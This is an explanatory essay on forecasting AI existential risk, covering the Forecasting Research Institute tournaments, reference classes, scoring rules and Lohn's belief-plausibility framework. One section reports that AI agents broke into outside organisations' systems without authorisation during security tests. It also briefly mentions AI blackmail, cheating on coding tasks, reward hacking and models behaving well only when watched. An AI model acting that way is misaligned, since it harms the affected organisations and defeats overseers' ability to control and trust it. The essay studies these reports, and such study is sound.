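In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute chose two groups of 11 participants because they strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, and two experts on AI risk or related fields. The concerned group consisted entirely of such experts.

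They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking to one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so some of the change did not come from the other side's arguments.

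Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also had similar expectations about how capable AI would become, but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

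The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report, calculates that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

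An example from the report shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic who starts at 1% has found a fairly informative question and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1%, because anyone who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. A yes has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which is respectable evidence, but it would still leave the sceptic's estimate far below 20%.

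The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations would change their minds. People often argue about progress on many ordinary AI capabilities and effects on the economy over the next few years, but these weren't strong cruxes for either side.

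Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect it was informative mostly because people expect their peers to change their minds only after learning something important. Social pressure could also be the reason, in which case members of each group might keep their shared view even when the evidence changes.

Some of the disagreement was about time. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable within the next thousand years. If 2030 is quiet, a forecaster who expects trouble in 2450 has no reason to become more or less worried.

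The definition of catastrophe also matters. An outcome counted only if humanity went extinct or suffered a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than 1 trillion dollars a year. This definition replaces "permanent" with a finite period, but one too long for anyone judging the forecasts to observe in full. It also excludes a permanent dictatorship over a rich, populous world, which Greaves's definition would include. One reader who otherwise agreed with the concerned group thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the report's focus on extinction confusing.

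The study had only 22 participants, chosen for their extreme disagreement, so we can't infer from it how the wider public or most AI researchers would respond. But its main result also appeared in an earlier tournament by the same institute, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

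This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Most of those projects could at least run an experiment on the disputed point, which the AI forecasters could not.

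### Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. These incidents look like the real-world demonstrations the sceptics had asked for. Whether they favour one forecast over another depends on what each theory predicted.

The two sides had already published opposite interpretations of earlier AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say it looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and quite unlike what we would see if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues interpret it as evidence for "human drives".

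Both theories easily explain the break-ins. People break into computers too, so an AI that does so needn't have an alien mind, but an AI with alien goals might also do it if a break-in helped with its task. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is probably close to 1. Either explains the break-ins better than the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. The incidents are therefore evidence against complacency about AI behaviour, and much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone.

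Barnett and colleagues' forecast allows for such events. They think the most plausible future risks have precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They call this concerning but very far from a reason to expect extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same kind of cheating as an early sign that a system's goals differ from what its developers wanted.

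The forecasters' cruxes don't settle the matter either. An AI that breaks into a computer meets only some of the criteria in the question about dangerous abilities, which also include copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A reader of the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues found some of the criteria unclear and uneven in difficulty. The reader thought one of them, infiltrating secure private computing clusters and operating in a decentralised way, would take a team of human engineers. Sceptics and concerned forecasters could easily disagree about whether a particular break-in came close to meeting the criteria.

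A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks the break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that turns out fine, should now raise that estimate to about 2%. If another sceptic who starts at 1% thinks careless testing would produce the break-ins just as often in either world, that sceptic should stay at 1%. Both have calculated correctly, and more detail about the same break-ins may not resolve their disagreement.

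Future incidents could be more informative if both sides made predictions first. If Barnett and colleagues are right that companies learn from failures, unauthorised break-ins should become rarer in later models given similar tests and opportunities, and a rise despite repeated fixes would count against their view. A falling rate should count against Yudkowsky and Soares, but they could answer that more capable systems had learned to behave well only when watched. To make that answer testable, they would have to say beforehand how researchers could tell whether a model had improved or was hiding something.

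## What a probability of an unprecedented outcome means

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but it doesn't determine the starting probability. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to estimate one, yet people cite estimates of that risk when they argue about policy.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to basing policy on such forecasts, though not to making them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability alone isn't one. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask to see the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the figure from a model, or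 appealing to personal judgement.

### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crash is the base rate. The insurer could group drivers by city, age or type of car, and no single grouping is the correct one. The choice matters little for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the estimates might vary by 20%. It matters more in politics. For example, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

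With AI the choice matters enormously. Take the question of whether humanity will die out within the next 75 years.

One reference class is other species. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt reports in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that the fossil record shows about one extinction per species per million years, which gives a 0.0075% chance of extinction over 75 years. Extinctions also come in bursts. About 34% of mammal species went extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, many because of human hunters, and at that rate the chance over 75 years is about 0.08%.

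Another class is new technologies. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone arguing that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed everybody, so the base rate is about zero. A hundred harmless inventions don't prove that the next one is harmless, so statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened k times in n trials, the rule puts its chance next time at

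(k + 1) / (n + 2).

For no extinctions in a hundred inventions, that is 1/102, or about 1%.

AI might instead belong with the transformations that changed whole economies. There have been perhaps two, farming and industry, and humanity survived both. Laplace's rule then gives a 25% chance that humanity would not survive the next one, but that figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption, which is 50% when there are no past cases.

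Steinhardt's main reference class is past catastrophes. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. The rate is inversely proportional to the death toll, so events that kill 10% occur at about 0.002 a year, or a 5% chance in the next 25 years. Steinhardt doesn't extrapolate beyond that. If the same relationship held up to 100%, extinction would have a rate of 0.0002 a year, or a 1.5% chance over 75 years.

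Alexander also offers a reference class that supports the opposite conclusion. About a dozen times, a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species, and each time the newer species wiped out the older one. That makes the base rate about 100%, or 93% by Laplace's rule.

| Reference class | Record | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Species, long-run average | One extinction per million years | 0.0075% |
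| Mammals, 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | 34% of species lost | 0.08% |
| Major inventions | 0 of about 100 | 1% |
| Past catastrophes | 11 since 1500, extrapolated to a 100% toll | 1.5% |
| Economic transformations | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| More intelligent successors | About 12 of 12 | 93% |

The highest estimate is about 12,000 times the lowest. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the two species rates and the catastrophe rate cover extinction from any cause over 75 years, while the other three assume that AI arrives in that time and belongs in the class.

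Some of these classes are worse than others. Steinhardt notes that a species can vanish from the record by gradually evolving into a new one, without any catastrophe, and this may account for some of the ancestors in the last row. Extrapolating the catastrophe rate to events that kill everyone is risky too. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, makes a similar extrapolation from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear mathematical pattern. Extended to the whole human race, the pattern gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover only three powers of ten in death toll, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

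Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and concludes that nobody can win it, because a base rate is only as good as the argument for using it. A defender of historical rates, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, replies that critics who call those rates arbitrary offer no other basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that and conclude that nobody has a basis for one. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

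Steinhardt uses history in a more defensible way. He finds that many past catastrophes involved something that could multiply, such as a germ, or a group that could coordinate, such as an army. AI can copy itself and might coordinate well, so he expects it to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Two-thirds of his 15% estimate therefore comes from his judgement about how closely AI resembles germs and armies.

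### A model

Some probabilities can be worked out without past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes says his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which one.

Asteroid impacts are the best real example, and estimates of their risk combine a model with observations. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid hits the Earth even though nobody has seen one hit. Physicists can also use nuclear weapons tests and physical calculations to estimate how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

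Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. As titotal adds, the estimate still leaves out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. For AI, the uncertainty concerns technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody has equations for either. Forecasters have modelled how much computation a machine might need to match the brain, but those models rest on much less well-supported assumptions and don't cover whether people would lose control of the machine.

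Carlsmith's figure is the product of six judgements, although the multiplication makes it look like the output of a model. If each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5. Multiplying also misled the forecaster Nate Silver in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked how the stages were linked, which is one of the problems Carlsmith listed.

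### Judgement

The only remaining basis for the estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters can reason well without being able to explain how, but they still need past cases or a theory to reason from. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share biases, which they may well do. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

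According to titotal, AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians must be far off.

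These respondents were members of the public, and specialists who have thought about the question for years may be harder to sway. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any figure between 1% and 10%, since those are the small numbers that come to mind when someone asks for a percentage.

### Why forecasters still want numbers

Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor. She works for Metaculus, so she has an interest in the outcome of this debate. She first argues that everybody makes claims about the future, and that using words instead of numbers makes those claims harder to compare. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly unlikely" meant as percentages, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman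 asks by how much.

When people state their estimates as numbers, others can also see more of their reasoning. In Hickman's example, one person thinks the risk is one in a million and another thinks it is 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, goes up only to 10.2%. The changes show that the two people had very different expectations about the near future.

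Hickman calls the first change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold, and no consistent person could make it. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one in a thousand chance after it, must already put the overall risk at

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

or more, which is ten times the stated starting point. The slip actually helps Hickman's case. Anyone can find it with a line of arithmetic, whereas nobody could have checked a move from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

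Hickman also argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers published confident and contradictory opinions. Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and readers could judge the forecast afterwards. Hickman thinks people should similarly keep track of who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress. A record of this would show whom to trust about progress, but not necessarily about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worth making.

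Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate as clearly as Hickman claims. People who agree on a number may still disagree on whether it is frightening. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word.

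### Not knowing is not the same as being safe

Alexander wrote *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander summarizes this as the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He objects that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would also have no idea what would happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

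Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each 1% doesn't show that the danger is small. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, but those possibilities needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimated risk further by inventing more of them.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is 50%. If someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and we don't know what either word means, he thinks we should treat yes and no as equally likely. But this rule also depends on how we divide the possibilities. The chance that AI ends in catastrophe is 50% if we consider only catastrophe or no catastrophe, but 33% if we consider catastrophe, abundance and something in between as three equally likely outcomes. Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI, because he thinks we know quite a lot about it. He reasons that most technologies don't destroy the world, but that AI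 is more likely to do so than, say, a new way of cracking walnuts. He puts the chance of extinction at 33%, but gives no calculation that a reader could check.

Modesty can also push an estimate too high. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to rule out a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ignorance justifies neither a number near zero nor one as high as 5%.

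If the critique is right, it also applies to confident optimists. Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade has no reference class, because a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" has never existed. His model depends on his judgement of how far talent limits discovery. Anyone who wanted a government to loosen its rules because abundance was 80% likely would face all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* argues that if we really knew so little about safety, optimists and pessimists should move towards each other's views.

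A reader made the same complaint to Narayanan and Kapoor, asking how they could know that restrictions were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They had already partly answered in a footnote, where they argue that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding what a democratic government may impose, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Their claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast about extinction, and it needs the kind of support they find missing elsewhere. Their prediction that AI will spread slowly, based on the precedent of electricity, needs that support too, though it has consequences that people can check within a few years.

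### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

A single probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the example of a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, which both have a 50% chance of landing heads. Alexander thinks a probability doesn't have to show this, because it describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

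In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance and argues that ignorance dominates in forecasts of AI catastrophe. He wants policymakers to ask, for every forecast, which of the two its probability reflects.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. We can ask three questions about the next roll:

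- How strongly does the evidence support a star? We know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is plausibility.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides we haven't seen. Once we have seen them all, the three answers are equal.

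For AI, Lohn would have an expert divide a total of 1 into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), written as [C, N, I]. Then

belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C/(C + N).

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn's most useful example is a pair of experts who both report a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
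|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant, as if catastrophe depended on the roll of a four-sided die with one bad side. A policymaker who trusts this expert should plan for a one-in-four chance of catastrophe and expect little from further research. The second expert has almost no evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out. In this case research could be very useful, and a small change in the triplet could move the 25% a lot. If C rose by just 0.001, to 0.002, the probability would rise to 40%. In the first expert's triplet, moving 0.001 from N to C would raise it only to 25.1%.

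Lohn also shows that experts can agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still report very different probabilities. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration described above started at 0.1% and 25%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] produce those figures respectively, though both put the belief in catastrophe at 0.05%. If those triplets were the groups' real views, the groups would disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Lohn doesn't claim the groups held these views, since nobody asked the participants for triplets.

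A weakness of the method is that its formula for probability assumes the hidden sides resemble the known ones. If we instead assume that each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, we expect 2.5 stars on the die and a probability of 5/12, or 42%. The same assumption would change the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on what we assume about the unknown part. That supports Lohn's complaint about single numbers, but it also means that a triplet can't be recovered from a probability without further questions. Lohn admits that experts may find belief and plausibility just as hard to estimate, and that they have had less practice at it.

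### When experts contradict each other

A government usually hears from several experts, so it needs a way to combine their judgments. Suppose one expert puts a weight of 0.15 on catastrophe and 0.85 on no catastrophe, and another puts 0.20 and 0.80. Lohn multiplies the parts of one triplet by the parts of the other. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, the weight on combinations where one expert expects catastrophe and the other doesn't.

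Dempster's rule, the standard method, discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts as independent sources, each with strong evidence against catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If both experts had meant that they were ignorant about the rest, the same two opening numbers would give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100% under either rule.

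AI experts are rarely independent, since they have mostly read the same arguments. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric mean of their figures and rescales it. In the case without ignorance, this gives about 17%, which is between the two experts' figures.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous test for such rules, and Lohn cites Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, when he warns of paradoxes. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through Dempster's rule. The conflict is

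0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999,

and the only agreement is on a tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. The rule makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

If one expert gave 99% to gradual disempowerment and 1% to extinction, and another gave 99% to abundance and 1% to extinction, combining their forecasts with Dempster's rule would give extinction a probability of 100%.

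Some people defend the rule. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, cites a 2005 argument by R. Haenni that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the case. Each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a chance of exactly zero, so if both were infallible, a tumour would be the only possibility left. The guide reworks the example so that only one doctor has to be right, and each main diagnosis then comes out about 50 times as plausible as a tumour.

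A little doubt about the doctors has a similar effect. Lohn allows analysts to move part of an expert's certainty into ignorance, and if we treat each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives 47% to each main diagnosis and 1% to a tumour. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that this does not fix the rule, because there is no theory for predicting when its result can be trusted. But hardly any expert on AI could honestly claim to have no ignorance, so an analyst who accepted such a claim would have made a mistake before applying the rule.

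Yager's rule passes Zadeh's test without any such adjustment. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* calculates that, in a version with 90% and 10%, the rule gives the shared diagnosis, a tumour, a weight of 0.01 and assigns the other 0.99 to ignorance. That result is sensible but gives the patient almost no information. Logarithmic pooling fails just as Dempster's rule does, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one expert says zero, so the tumour is the only diagnosis left with a nonzero probability.

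Lohn does not work through Zadeh's case, but he acknowledges that the existence of several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming. He says that no rule is best in every situation. The choice depends on whether the experts are independent and why they disagree. An adviser could therefore pick the rule that suits a preferred policy, so a government should at least ask to see the separate triplets before anyone combines them.

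### What a government should do with the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to set aside probabilities of extinction and to reject restrictions on AI development that depend on them. They worry that officials will multiply a made-up probability by an enormous loss. For example, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a policy process that responds faster to new evidence. They also want forecasters to explain their methods, and they would ignore surveys that report only an average.

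The reader who complained about their confidence asked that policies also be helpful if the risk is high. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction. If its drawbacks are 0.003% as bad as extinction, it is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.006%, and every reference class in the table gives a higher risk than that. If its drawbacks are 5% as bad, the risk has to be above 10%, and only the two least reliable reference classes give a risk that high. A government can therefore justify precautions with small drawbacks without settling the dispute, but not ones with very large drawbacks.

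Hickman advises policymakers to decide what level of risk they would find unacceptable, identify the events that would come before a catastrophe, and watch how forecasts change as those events happen or fail to happen. She considers these warning signs more important than the exact spread of the estimates, and she takes no position on how far to restrict AI. Alexander's main advice is that officials shouldn't treat the lack of a reliable number as permission to carry on. He would also have them treat an informed person's estimate as a summary of that person's reasoning, and read the reasoning if they doubt the estimate.

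Lohn would keep asking for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He expects the answers to show where experts differ. He also notes that great ignorance leads to alarmingly high plausibility, which could motivate more aggressive policy. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object to restrictions based on plausibility even more strongly than to those based on probability, since a proposition can become highly plausible simply because nobody has studied it.

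These questions don't separate the risk from the response to it. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that if we were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be foolish. Climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. When an expert tells a minister that the risk is 5%, the minister needs to know whether that figure assumes the government will act.

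## What a forecaster's record can show

A minister who can't judge an expert's reasoning might ask how the expert's earlier forecasts turned out. Investors choose advisers this way, and a forecaster with a good record can give an estimate without explaining it. But a record on other questions helps in judging AI forecasts only if the same skill applies to AI and the record is long enough to separate skill from luck.

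### Grading a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once its question has resolved. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(f − x)².

The logarithmic score is

−ln(f) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

Lower scores are better under both rules. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance gets these scores:

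| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 and 0.69 whatever happens.

Both rules reward people for stating what they really believe. If the true probability is p, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second part is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero only when f equals p.

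The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on extreme mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, and no later success can make up for it.

A forecaster's score means little by itself, because anyone can do well on easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. Researchers also compare them with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change.

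### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 1% chance, and another with a worse record gives it one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% figure. Someone can be slightly better at everyday questions and still overestimate every rare danger ten-thousandfold, and they think no scoring rule adequately penalizes that mistake.

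Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G also knows it but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion before F had the same chance of a better Brier score.

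They reason in a footnote that F and G disagree on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those. Averaged over all questions, G's logarithmic score is worse by about 0.000025 and G's Brier score by about 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single question by a few tenths. Averaging over N questions shrinks that noise by a factor of √N, so N has to be enormous before the noise is smaller than the gap between F's and G's scores.

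The footnote drops all constants except powers of 1%. Including the dropped constants gives roughly 2 billion and 2 trillion, so the trillion is about right and the hundred million is too low.

A bigger problem is that F and G answer different questions in this experiment. Most of the noise arises because one of them happens to get luckier questions than the other. Tournaments usually set everyone the same questions, and then F and G have identical scores on 99% of them, luck included. Only the gap between their scores matters. With the logarithmic score, the gap has an average of 0.000025 and a standard deviation of 0.005 per question, and the number of questions needed is about

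(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000,

where 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000. These figures are rough, because they depend on about five unlikely events actually happening, but they are about a thousand times and more than ten million times smaller than the published ones.

Even 80,000 questions is far more than any person will answer. AI systems could answer that many, and their forecasts are becoming more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released two years later. Somebody would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

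The organisers could also leave out the questions on which F and G agree. Only about 1,100 of the 108,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and a tournament made up of such questions could expose G. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that outcome had only a 5% chance by their own figures, while a rival who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would have expected it.

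It is therefore possible to detect exaggerated tail risks, but ordinary records don't do so because ordinary tournaments include few questions about very unlikely events. Those questions would also be about floods, coups and market crashes, so a forecaster who answered many of them well could know how rare coups are and still have no idea how likely people are to lose control of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to exaggerate risks, because it penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an event's probability is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 1%. The forecast with the best expected score is the weighted average, about 0.4%, even though the forecaster thinks the lower figure is more likely. But that average is also how likely the forecaster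 should think the event is, given those doubts, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to link short-range accuracy with views on extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

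*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, explained them, and read and criticised one another's reasoning. The institute paid them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Many of the 172 questions had deadlines within a few years, so that researchers could later check whether the participants who answered these accurately held different views about 2100 from the other participants.

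The medians for 2100 were far apart. The all-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

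Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is.

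The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Participants in the same discussion complained about the work, including one who had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and often waited over a week for feedback.

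By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
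|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

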